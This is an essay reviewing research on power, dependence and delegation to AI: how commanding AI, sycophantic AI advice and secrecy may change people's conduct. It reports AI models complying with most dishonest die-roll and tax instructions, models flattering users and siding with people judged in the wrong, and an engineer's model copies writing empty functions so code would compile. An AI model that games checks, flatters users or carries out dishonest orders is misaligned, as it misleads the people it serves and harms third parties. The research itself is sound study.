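Listeners with a lower sense of power felt more distress and more compassion the more distressed the talker was. The standardised slopes were 0.36 for distress and 0.31 for compassion, where 0 means no relationship. Listeners with a higher sense of power showed neither pattern. Their slopes were −0.02 for distress and −0.19 for compassion, and the second was not significantly different from zero. They had even heard somewhat more intense stories, according to two people who rated the recordings without knowing what the study was about. Their heart measurements suggested that they calmed themselves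 down as the talker became more upset, though the researchers called this interpretation speculative.

Van Kleef and colleagues found no sign that powerful listeners were worse at noticing the distress. The correlation between how distressed talkers felt and how distressed listeners thought they were was weak in both groups, at 0.22 for powerful listeners and 0.24 for the others. But powerful listeners were less keen to get to know their partner, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the link between the talker's distress and the less powerful listeners' feelings disappeared. The researchers suggest that powerful people depend less on others and therefore invest less in them.

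If this is right, better information wouldn't solve the problem. An engineer could ask an AI system to summarise how a change had affected a program's users, and learn that many were upset. The summary would help an engineer who hadn't known this, but not one who already knew and didn't much mind.

However, the explanation is less secure than the result. Students rated their wish to befriend their partner after the conversations, so listeners may have lost interest because the story hadn't moved them, rather than being unmoved because they lacked interest. The researchers measured power instead of assigning it, and they note that people who feel powerful may already have plenty of friends. They also didn't measure how much students depended on others. Their scale asked about influence over others, which an engineer working alone with AI may not have.

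The study is more relevant because even its "less powerful" listeners felt fairly powerful. The average sense of power was 5.19 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so a student one standard deviation below average scored about 4.3, still above the middle of the scale. Comparing fairly confident students with very confident ones is closer to the change that AI might bring about in an ordinary professional than comparing powerless people with their superiors would be. But this was a single study of 59 pairs, and several of its results were only just significant.

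### Distance without a hierarchy

Joe Magee and Pamela Smith (2013), in *The Social Distance Theory of Power*, connected these findings to Emerson's definition. They treat power as asymmetric dependence, where one side needs the other much more than the other needs it. The more dependent side has a reason to seek closeness and the other has little reason to respond, so the powerful person feels more distant from the weaker one than the weaker one does from them. Psychologists also have evidence that people think about distant things more abstractly. Magee and Smith conclude that powerful people will tend to think of others in general terms, and that others will influence and move them less.

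A publisher who depends on his translator, for example, knows that she works slowly in August because her children are at home. Once he hardly needs her, he thinks of her as a translation cost. He is then more likely to make a decision that ruins her summer, even though he hasn't started to dislike her and may be polite when they meet.

This is a good description of the carelessness that might come with AI, but the theory is about unequal dependence. If the engineer and the colleagues don't need each other, neither has power over the other in Emerson's sense. They may still become distant, because they have less reason to be close. People who retire on a good pension also stop needing most of their former colleagues, and few people think that retirement corrupts them. Distance is dangerous when someone can greatly affect people without needing them, so the risk from AI is greatest where it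 makes its users more able to affect others and less dependent on them.

Researchers haven't tested this combination properly, and the work on personal power and stereotyping gives little evidence that independence alone makes people less considerate.

Research on status gives some reason for optimism. Status is the respect others have for someone, while power is control over what others need, and one job often brings both. Blader, Shirako and Chen (2016) separated the two and found that status made people more inclined than power did to take others' perspectives. This fits the dependence account well, because people with status depend on others to keep respecting them.

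### What AI could replace

Someone can need other people for several things, and AI wouldn't replace them all to the same extent.

- Labour is the clearest case, as Sumner's port of Bun showed. Work done at a computer is easier to replace than work such as nursing or plumbing, so even a very capable engineer will need many people for a while.
- AI can replace much expertise, such as explaining a contract or a scan. But people also go to lawyers and doctors because the law requires a licensed person, or because they want somebody to be responsible if things go wrong. Those needs would remain even if the AI gave better answers.
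- AI can give advice at any hour and never gets tired of the question. It may also flatter, and it has nothing to lose if the plan fails. A business partner who would lose her savings has a reason to object, and she can refuse to go along with it.
- AI can provide some company, since people can talk to it about their day or their worries. How far it reduces their wish for friends probably varies a lot from person to person.
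- Esteem is the hardest to replace. A person who wants to be admired usually wants it from someone who could have decided otherwise.

People also need others not to stop them, and AI would remove this need only if it let its user defeat or evade the authorities.

AI may also shift a person's dependence from one group to another. Sumner needed fewer engineers but relied on Anthropic for the model, so Fiske would expect him to pay close attention to Anthropic. That dependence would also weaken if several suppliers competed for his business.

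### The argument that owners will stop caring

In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, the philosopher Dan Williams suggests that AI may change society most by making people need each other less. He expects the largest effects to come from superintelligent tools "that serve human interests too well", and rejects the idea that the main danger is AI systems that turn on humanity. He warns that his story is speculative and not very rigorous.

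The table of the publisher and the translator shows how good tools could have this effect. Nothing goes wrong with the AI in any row, and each person who adopts it does so because it is useful. The publisher gets cheaper translations, and in the last row the translator no longer needs a publisher. But the cohesion of their relationship falls from 4 to 1, which neither of them chose. If this happened in most relationships, people would have much less reason to put up with each other or settle their disagreements.

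A harsher version of the argument is about those who own the AI:

1. Employers and governments treat ordinary people well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.
2. AI that can do nearly all of this work would let its owners become rich and well defended without them.
3. People whose labour nobody needs can't gain anything by withholding it, for example by going on strike.
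4. So the owners would lose an important reason to care about everyone else.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud applies this argument to states. In an interview with the podcast host Wilbin, he describes liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. He estimates a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. He thinks this could happen even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals.

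This argument doesn't depend on power corrupting anyone, because an owner who had only ever been kind for profit would stop once kindness was no longer profitable, without any change of character. The psychological studies suggest instead that a person who really did care would come to care less. If both are true, they reinforce each other, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The failure of the E task to replicate therefore doesn't weaken the economic argument.

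Needing other people only sometimes makes someone treat them well. Slave owners needed the labour of the people they enslaved, and treated them terribly. Emerson's theory explains why. Enslaved people could rarely withhold their work without risking their lives, so being needed gave them very little power. Someone who needs workers has a reason to treat them well if they can leave, but also a reason to stop them leaving if he can get away with it. AI that replaced labour would remove both reasons.

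We should therefore expect indifference from the owners more than cruelty. How bad that is depends on what other people have left. Most of us get on fine with millions of strangers who are indifferent to us, because we don't need anything from them in particular. But indifference is disastrous when it comes from the only people who control food or income. That makes the third row of the table the dangerous one, because the translator depends on the publisher more than ever when he has the least need for her work.

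The argument also applies only at a very large scale. Someone who replaces a team of programmers with AI still needs farmers, doctors and the police. To stop needing other people altogether, a person would have to replace nearly all the work others do, or own so much of the AI doing it that everyone else depended on them. This would describe a few owners of labour-replacing AI, or someone with the capabilities of a state, much better than it describes Sumner.

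### What the others could do about it

Emerson thought that very unequal relationships are unstable, and identified four ways to make them more equal. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side has, or find it elsewhere. It can join with others in the same position, so that the stronger side can't turn to them instead. It can also make the stronger side want something that only the weaker side can give.

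The translator found an alternative when she used AI to publish for herself. This works if the technology is cheap and widely available. Workers can also join together, as they do in trade unions. Emerson gave the example of a university dean, who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty agree that the demand is reasonable. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

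Faculty can restrain a dean only because he needs them to run the university. If AI could teach and grade, he would lose nothing even if every lecturer refused to work. Rulers, too, have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. People whose work is no longer needed can't use the threat of stopping. They could still vote or go to court, but that would restrain the AI's owner only if the owner had to obey the result.

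The remaining option is to make the stronger side want something, and Emerson thought that groups do this by giving status. He imagined a group of five whose members all care equally about belonging to it. The group depends most on its most valued member, at 5 out of 5, but that person would be welcome in other groups and depends on this one only at 1. This puts the group at a disadvantage of 4, and its most valued member is likely to be the first to leave. If the group gives that person enough prestige, his or her dependence rises to 5 and the disadvantage disappears. Prestige works because it is easy to give and many people want it badly. Emerson also reported a consistent experimental result, that in groups whose membership kept changing, the members at the top and bottom of the status order conformed most.

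People with nothing else to offer an AI-amplified individual could still give or withdraw respect. The work on status suggests that wanting respect gives a person a reason to consider how others see things. Powerful people do seem to keep wanting it. Feenstra and colleagues cite experiments by Hildreth and Anderson (2016) in which powerful people who had to work together fought more over status and shared less information than people with less power.

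However, the same experiments suggest that the powerful may mostly want respect from each other. A founder who cares only what five other founders think has little reason to be considerate to anyone else. By Emerson's two conditions, other people's esteem, like their labour, restrains someone only if they want it and can't easily get it elsewhere. Someone who can pay for admirers, or who is satisfied with an AI system's praise, can get it elsewhere. People can also win admiration by conquering or humiliating others, so wanting it makes someone considerate only if the people whose opinion matters to them value consideration.

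An owner can force people to work and still get the work, but forced praise is worth much less to anyone who knows it was forced. A person who wants real admiration therefore has to leave other people free to refuse it. How much this protects those people depends on whether the person seeking admiration can tell when it is real, and cares whether it is.

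## Does commanding AI systems change people the way commanding people does?

A person who replaces a team with AI still gives orders all day, as Sumner did for his 11 days, and giving orders is a large part of a manager's job. Most experiments on power can't show whether commanding AI affects someone the way managing people does, because the participants were dealing with people or believed they were.

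Fast and Schroeder (2020) pointed out in *Power and decision making* that people had only experienced power over other people. They thought AI could change this, because companies can make a digital assistant seem like a person of low status, which may make its users feel powerful.

They named two main ways in which power affects decisions. It makes people concentrate more on their goals, and it brings to mind what people expect of someone in a particular role. Someone who thinks bosses should be tough may become tougher on becoming a boss, and someone who thinks bosses should look after their staff may become kinder.

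An engineer who feels powerful while directing AI could become more single-minded even without any staff. The effect of role expectations is harder to predict, because people have firm ideas about how a boss, a parent or an officer should behave but hardly any about how someone in charge of a hundred AI systems should. The engineer might act like a boss or like someone using a calculator. Fast and Schroeder called it unclear whether power over AI would have the same psychological consequences as power over humans.

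### Feeling in charge of an assistant

Much of the later research is about household assistants. *Can the Internet of Things Persuade Me?* describes an experiment with an app for controlling devices at home, which presented its agent to some users as a servant and to others as a companion. Users with the servant felt more power over the devices when the app ran a whole smart home, but not when it ran only a smart fridge. So AI can give people a sense of power, and how much may depend on how many things they control through it.

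The servant was also better at persuading its users. They felt less threat to their freedom, and feeling in charge seems to have made them easier to influence.

Uysal, Bezençon and Alavi (2020), in *Facing Alexa, the powerful lower their guard*, found something similar in a survey of 396 owners of home assistants. The more human the assistant seemed to people with a high sense of power, the less they worried about privacy, while people with a low sense of power worried more. The researchers suggest that powerful people overestimate their control over the device. The effect was small, though, and their statistical model fitted the data poorly on two of three standard measures. The survey also measured how powerful people felt in general, so it can't show whether owning an assistant makes anyone feel powerful.

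Tassiello, Tillotson and Rome (2021), in *Alexa, order me a pizza!*, ran a series of experiments on buying food and drink through voice assistants, and used psychological power to help explain what people chose. Ng (2023), in *Use of Artificially Intelligent Voice Assistant and Uniqueness Seeking in Consumption*, announced two experiments on whether using an assistant raises the sense of power, but the announcement contains no results. The outcomes in this research are purchases, privacy worries and attitudes to a device. None of them concerns how users treat other people, so the research provides little evidence on Acton's claim that power corrupts.

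Directing AI at work is somewhat like managing people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead AI agents in solving problems. They also randomly assigned the same people to lead several human teams and measured how much each leader improved a team's results. Leaders who did well with the agents tended to do well with people. In both settings, the best leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation.

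This makes it more plausible that directing AI feels like managing, at least to people who are good at it. But the experiment measured only skill, and a skilled manager can still exploit people. It also didn't test whether leading AI teaches people to ask questions or whether people who already ask them do better.

Some users defer to AI rather than command it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, describes people who treat the AI as an authority and let it write complete scripts for personal decisions, which they appear to follow word for word. The research on power doesn't predict that obeying an adviser would make someone arrogant.

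### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on dishonesty in what people ask AI to do. The first two main studies used the private die-roll task, in which people report a roll that only they see. Participants earned one cent per point reported over ten rolls, so an honest participant could expect about 35 cents, and one who always claimed a six would get 60.

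Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Rates of honesty were almost the same in the first study, of 597 people, and the second, of 801.

| How the report was made | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
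| Machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports, ranging from honest to always six | about 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that most people like money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. A participant who writes the rules has to state that the machine should report a two as a six, which is plainly a lie. A participant with the dial turns it towards profit without saying how the machine should get there, and can then collect the money from a lie they never told or put into words.

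People can be vague in ordinary language too. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one participant in a later experiment told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though. One participant in four was dishonest even when writing explicit rules, compared with one in twenty of those who reported the rolls themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this. One of them, Zoe Rahwan, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that delegation is "like having a buffer" that lowers a person's own moral accountability. The difference may also arise because a rule-writer decides whether to lie only once, in advance, while a person reporting ten rolls has to decide each time.

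The 15% figure is also hard to interpret, because the dial had seven settings and someone who picked one at random would land on the fully honest end about 14% of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting because it looked like a sensible compromise, without realising that it meant lying. The researchers got similar results when they relabelled the ends as not prioritising profit at all and fully prioritising it. That rules out some confusion about the wording, but people may still have been drawn to the middle. The results from the training examples are harder to explain this way, because choosing at random among the three sets would give 33% honesty, and the researchers had checked that people understood what a machine trained on each set would do.

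In the second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more of them to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so regardless of how they had to give instructions. This suggests that people didn't delegate to get an excuse to cheat, although many cheated when vague instructions gave them one.

Sumner's copies of the model wrote empty functions to get his code to compile, which was a harmless version of the same problem. He noticed them because he needed the program to work. If the shortcut had cheated his customers and made him richer, he would have had less reason to look, and he could truthfully have said that he never asked for it. Orders such as "increase sales" or "reduce our tax bill" leave plenty of room for shortcuts like that, and people with many AI systems will probably rely on such orders because they can't spell out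 every step for each system.

### Human agents and AI agents

These results come from comparing people who give orders to a machine with people who act for themselves. To learn whether commanding AI differs from commanding people, researchers have to keep the orders the same and change who receives them. Köbis and colleagues did this in their third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine.

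Participants described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. Outside raters who read the instructions saw no difference either.

The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35% to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person. The gap was statistically significant, and the researchers point out that two percentage points would matter to a tax authority, but it is much smaller than the differences between rules, examples and goals.

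In the closest available comparison, people gave AI much the same orders as they gave other people. This counts against the idea that commanding AI makes someone more dishonest than commanding a human assistant does. But they didn't behave any better with AI either, as one might have hoped if power corrupts people because it lets them boss other people around.

AI agents complied with dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them to comply. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, many refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests, whereas AI models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for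 machines and machines received those meant for people.

In Emerson's sense, then, people had more power over the AI systems than over the human agents. Human staff would carry out perhaps a third of a boss's fully dishonest orders, while these AI models would carry out most of them, so the harm could double or triple without the boss becoming a worse person.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages may not describe current systems. The researchers also tried to make the models refuse. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting, and the ban worked best when added to the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating under every version of the reminder, but the reminders worked less well on the other three.

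A ban that works best when it is written into the user's instructions is a poor safeguard against the user, and someone who runs a model on their own machines could leave it out. Gratch and Fast (2022) had already warned in *The power to harm* that people who can tell an assistant how to do a job, as well as what to do, in effect dictate its ethics.

In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A boss who wants to hire a dishonest person has to find one, trust them to keep quiet, and perhaps work with someone they dislike, but none of these obstacles would deter anyone from choosing a machine.

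Colleagues also restrain one another in less dramatic ways. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023) describes how teammates form emotional bonds and object to one another's misconduct, and how these checks weaken when people deal with each other through virtual assistants. In Ethical Systems' *It's Time to Take "Corrupt AI" Seriously*, Köbis writes that when AI replaces officials in a government department, fewer people remain who could report corruption.

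Before the delegation experiments, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, reviewed the evidence on how AI might lead people into wrongdoing. They distinguished four roles that a person or a machine can play: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. They thought that, so far, AI was probably no more corrupting than people as a role model or adviser. They worried more about AI partners and delegates, because these let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves.

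The later experiments support the earlier concern about AI delegates, mainly because the machines complied so readily. The conclusion about AI advisers is worth re-examining because it came before millions of people started asking chatbots for advice about their marriages.

### Advice that always agrees

A 2021 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times gives the example of an AI system that analyses sales calls and suggests deceiving customers to raise profits. Researchers have since studied a more common fault in advice, sycophancy, which is the tendency of an adviser, human or AI, to say what the listener wants to hear.

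Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

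They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

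Supportive replies made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. In the first experiment, they rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to repair the quarrel than those who read criticism. The differences were smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points, when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

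The sycophantic replies may have worked partly because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Psychologists have attributed a similar neglect of other viewpoints to power, but here sycophantic advice could produce it in someone with no power.

However, the experiments did not compare either group with people who had a neutral adviser. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same paper that they instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. The researchers did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement.

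Another difficulty with the live conversations is that nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the people the critical AI persuaded to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. That makes them better evidence that flattery leads people astray, though the live conversations are more informative about how it affects people in their own quarrels.

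### Courtiers for everyone

A ruler surrounded by courtiers is in a similar position. Courtiers agree because the ruler can promote or ruin them, and a ruler who enjoys agreement keeps the agreeable ones. The participants likewise rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues worry that companies therefore have little reason to correct the sycophancy.

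But unlike courtiers, who flatter powerful people, the AI models flattered everyone, even though no participant could promote or punish them. Someone who later becomes powerful through AI may already have spent years with advisers who take their side, whereas self-made rulers in the past would have met some disagreement as they rose.

Rulers can also guess why their courtiers agree with them, and allow for it. The participants, however, often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", and flattery affected people more when they thought its source was objective. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the flattery changed their judgement equally in both groups. This fits the 2021 review's view that an AI adviser is no more corrupting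 than a human one, though AI flatters more often and is always available. The supposed person was a stranger, so we can't tell how an AI would compare with a trusted minister who has spent ten years learning what pleases the ruler.

One advantage of courtiers as advisers is that a minister who gives the king bad advice has rivals who would gain from exposing it. Copies of the same model are more likely to share a fault, so someone who consults sixty of them could get the same reassurance sixty times. Sumner could also rely on a compiler and a test suite, which didn't depend on any model's opinion, but there is no such test for whether to apologise to a business partner or whether a plan to take over an industry is wise.

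On the other hand, it is easier to get criticism from an AI than from a subordinate. A courtier whom the king orders to speak freely will still worry about being punished for it. Cheng and colleagues got a model to disagree with everybody by changing its instructions, so a powerful person who wants criticism could have it at any hour for almost nothing. People disagree about whether an AI would remain honest with a ruler who didn't want criticism. The participants' ratings suggest that many people wouldn't ask for criticism.

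### Small sums and short conversations

All of these participants had ordinary capabilities, and none came close to being an AI-amplified individual. In the delegation experiments, the AI reported die rolls or filled in a simple tax return, which the participants could easily have done themselves. Cheating on the die rolls would have earned them about 25 cents more. In the sycophancy experiments, the AI gave advice on quarrels with relatives, flatmates and friends.

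The exposure was just as limited. The live conversation was part of a 20-minute survey, and the researchers recorded what people intended to do about their quarrels but did not check whether they did it. Repeated exposure could make people depend more on flattery, or notice it and stop taking it seriously. The experiment also drew participants into delegating, and after trying both ways, 74% of them said they would rather do the task themselves in future. People who build a business out of AI systems have chosen to delegate, and may differ from the participants in other ways.

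The problem with vague orders may get worse as AI becomes more capable. A participant with one machine and ten die rolls could easily predict what "maximize profit" would lead to. Someone who gives a goal to a hundred AI systems, each of which passes parts of the job to others, may honestly not know what they will do, and finding out would take effort. But that person would also have more to lose from a scandal and could assign some of the systems to check the others.

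The delegation and sycophancy experiments also did not test whether people carry anything over from AI to their dealings with people. A participant who turned the dial to profit may have been honest an hour later, in which case the dial gave them an opportunity without changing their character. To look for contempt like that found by Kipnis, researchers would have to assign people at random to run a project for several months with human staff, with AI systems, or alone, and then see how they treat someone who works for them. Commanding AI would seem to do no harm of its own if the people who had directed it behaved like those who had worked alone, but if they behaved like those who had managed staff, people could pick up the habits of a bad boss from directing AI.

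## How do people behave when nobody can find out what they did?

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man and an unjust man would both steal and kill as they pleased if each had such a ring. On this view, people behave well only because they can't get away with behaving badly. Glaucon doesn't believe this and wants Socrates to refute it. Socrates argues that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer's soul even if nobody finds out, so a really just person would behave the same with or without the ring.

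Most people in high positions can't act unseen. Staff see what a manager does, auditors check a company's accounts, and journalists follow politicians. Someone who works alone with AI systems on their own machines may have no witnesses, and other people may not know that the capability exists.

Economists and psychologists have done hundreds of experiments in which people could cheat or be selfish in secret, although the temptations were much smaller than the chance to rule a country.

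### Lying about a die

The simplest test is the private die-roll task, a version of which Köbis and colleagues used to study delegation to AI. Only the participant sees the roll, so the researcher can't tell whether any particular person lied, but can work out how much the group lied overall.

Suppose 600 people each roll a fair die in private and get a dollar for each point they report. About 100 of them should roll a six. If 162 report one, about 62 people must have lied, because chance would rarely produce so large an excess. Those 62 came from the about 500 people who rolled something else, so at least 12% of the people who could gain by lying did so.

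The researcher can also estimate lying from the number of people who report a one. If 100 people should have rolled a one but only 42 report it, then about 58% of those who rolled a one lied, since nobody gains by falsely claiming a one. This estimate is far above the first, but people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying, so their rate is an upper bound for everybody else's. The first estimate is too low if some people lied but claimed only a four or a five.

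*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is what people would earn on average if everyone were honest and 1 is what they would earn if everyone claimed the maximum, the average score was 0.234. People therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a die that pays a dollar a point, they would earn about $4.09 each, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the maximum.

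About half the participants were students, and the rest included bankers, children and nuns. The results hardly changed with larger prizes, up to 50 dollars. People who made the same decision repeatedly, in some studies up to 50 times, claimed less on average than people who made it once, so they did not seem to learn to cheat with practice. The money usually came from the researchers, but Abeler and colleagues found very similar behaviour in almost a dozen studies where it came from another participant, so that lying more obviously harmed someone.

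*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered more kinds of experiment, with 44,050 choices in all. In the die-roll experiments, people claimed an average of $4.24 on the same dollar-a-point scale, and an estimated 52% lied. The researchers also found signs that journals had preferred studies that showed more lying, so both figures may be somewhat high.

The 52% comes from the second method, which counts missing ones, and Gerlach and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The method can also go badly wrong in small studies. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on a research methods blog, describes a study in which 60 students each flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for every tail they reported. Nobody reported zero tails, so the meta-analysis counted all 60 as liars. But only about four of them should have flipped no tails, so the conclusion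 about all 60 rests on what those four did. Gerlach and colleagues thanked the bloggers, corrected some mistakes in their data and got 50%, but that figure has the same weakness as a description of people in general.

The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In the delegation experiments, about 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest.

### Why people stop at five

In almost every experiment with six outcomes, more than a sixth of the participants claimed the second-highest one. This is strange if Glaucon is right, because a six pays more than a five and neither can be disproved.

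Abeler and colleagues compared many explanations and found that only two closely related ones fitted all their evidence. In both, people dislike lying and also dislike looking like liars. They illustrated one of them with a simple formula for how much a person values reporting a number:

value = money received − 3 if the report is a lie − *w* × share of liars among people reporting that number

Here the die pays 1 to 6, and *w*, which varies from 0 to 12 between people, measures how much a person minds looking like a liar. When everyone chooses by this formula, about 37% of the people who report a six are lying, as are 15% of those who report a five and none of those who report a lower number. The table applies the formula to three people who have all rolled a one.

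| How much the person minds looking like a liar (*w*) | Value of reporting one | Value of reporting five | Value of reporting six | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.89 | Six |
| 6 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.78 | Five |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.70 | One |

The second person lies but claims a five because sixes look more suspicious. People who roll a three or more never lie, because they can gain at most 3 and their dislike of lying cancels that gain. The formula predicts that only about 13% of all participants lie, even though well over half of those who rolled a one do. The example of 600 people above uses the formula's predictions, which are close to the average of the real experiments. Abeler and colleagues chose the numbers to fit the data and offer the formula as a demonstration, so 13% isn't a measurement. But the formula does show that the results are compatible with far fewer liars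 than the headline figure of 52%.

The formula's predictions are far from the data if it leaves out the dislike of lying. The dislike of looking like a liar is needed to explain another experiment by the same researchers, in which people drew a chip worth either 4 or 10. When a tenth of the chips were tens, about 39% of those who drew a four claimed a ten, compared with about 68% when six-tenths were tens. Both figures assume that nobody who drew a ten claimed a four. The gain from lying was the same in both cases, but a claim to have drawn a ten was easier to believe when tens were common.

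So the die-roll task hides people less well than the ring did. Nobody else can see the roll, but the researcher sees the claim and may doubt it. A person with secret AI might be in a similar position. If they work alone and deliver a year's work in two weeks, they will have to answer questions, and they may hold back to avoid them, like the person who reports a five. This restraint would weaken as other people got the same tools and such results became common.

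### Giving when nobody can know

Economists have also tried to hide the decision itself. They mostly used the dictator game, in which one person, the "dictator", divides some money with a stranger who has no say. Dictators give away about 28% of the money on average, but they usually know that the researcher will see what they do.

*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991; journal version 1994) describes a double-blind experiment, in which neither the other participants nor the researchers could know who gave what. The researchers gave 14 people in one room a plain envelope each. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, chose ten items to keep and sealed the rest in the envelope, so that every envelope felt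 equally thick. A participant acting as monitor then took the envelopes to the people in another room. A recipient who found ten blank slips couldn't be sure that there had been any money to share.

Two-thirds of the 36 people with money gave nothing, and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two split the money equally, and one gave away nine dollars. People were less generous than in any of the researchers' other games, and the researchers concluded that people in such experiments are generous mainly because of what they expect others to think or do.

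In one of the other games, people won the dictator's role by doing well in a quiz, and the instructions told them they had earned it. They also gave little, and the amount was not statistically significantly different from what people with secret envelopes gave (p = 0.09). Feeling entitled to the money may therefore reduce giving nearly as much as secrecy does. People who have built their own AI systems might well feel they have earned whatever the systems bring in.

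EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes a 1996 follow-up in which three of the same researchers removed the secrecy in steps. They first dropped the monitor and the envelopes without money, then let the researchers see who gave what, and finally had each person deal directly with a researcher to get paid. Giving rose roughly as they had predicted, though most of the differences between individual versions were not significant. Even in the fully anonymous game, about 40% of people still shared something, according to *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002).

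Researchers disagree about whether the experimenter's presence matters. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, pointed out that earlier studies had changed several things at once. They made the same change in anonymity in three common games and found no significant effect in any. Their study is a better test of anonymity alone, and it makes Hoffman's result look less general. People who receive an envelope with blank slips and a cardboard box to hide in may also infer that the researchers expect them to keep the money.

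Making people identifiable also had mixed effects. Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, asked people in a shopping mall to divide money on video, with permission to put the recording on the internet. Offers were high compared with other experiments, and some people gave everything away, but a fair number still kept it all.

### People who didn't know it was a study

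Even the person with the cardboard box knew that somebody had set up an experiment about sharing. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, avoided this by putting a transparent envelope through the letterbox of each of 40 homes in the Dutch city of Tilburg. It contained two five-euro notes and a card from Tilburg University thanking a volunteer for his help. The volunteer lived at a different address, so the envelope seemed to have been misdelivered. A household could keep the money without the volunteer ever learning who had it, and sending it on took some effort.

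About half of the households returned the envelope. Stoop also gave the same envelope to three groups of 40 people who knew they were in a study: students in a laboratory, townspeople in a laboratory and townspeople at home. They returned it at about the same rate. But he calculated that he would have needed 1,296 people in each group to establish a difference of the size he saw, about five percentage points, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

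According to *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Winking and Mizer got a very different result in Las Vegas. A man approached people waiting alone at a bus stop, said he was late for the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips he had no time to use. A second man stood nearby, talking on his phone. In one version, the first man added that they could split the chips with the other man however they wanted. None of the 60 people gave the second man any chips. People at similar bus stops who had agreed to take part in a study did share.

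The experiment gives Glaucon little support, because the people in Las Vegas weren't acting in secret. The man who had given them the chips knew what he had said, and the stranger was standing close enough to receive some. They kept the chips because people don't normally split a gift with whoever is standing nearby. The experiment does show that people are unusually generous when they know they are in a study.

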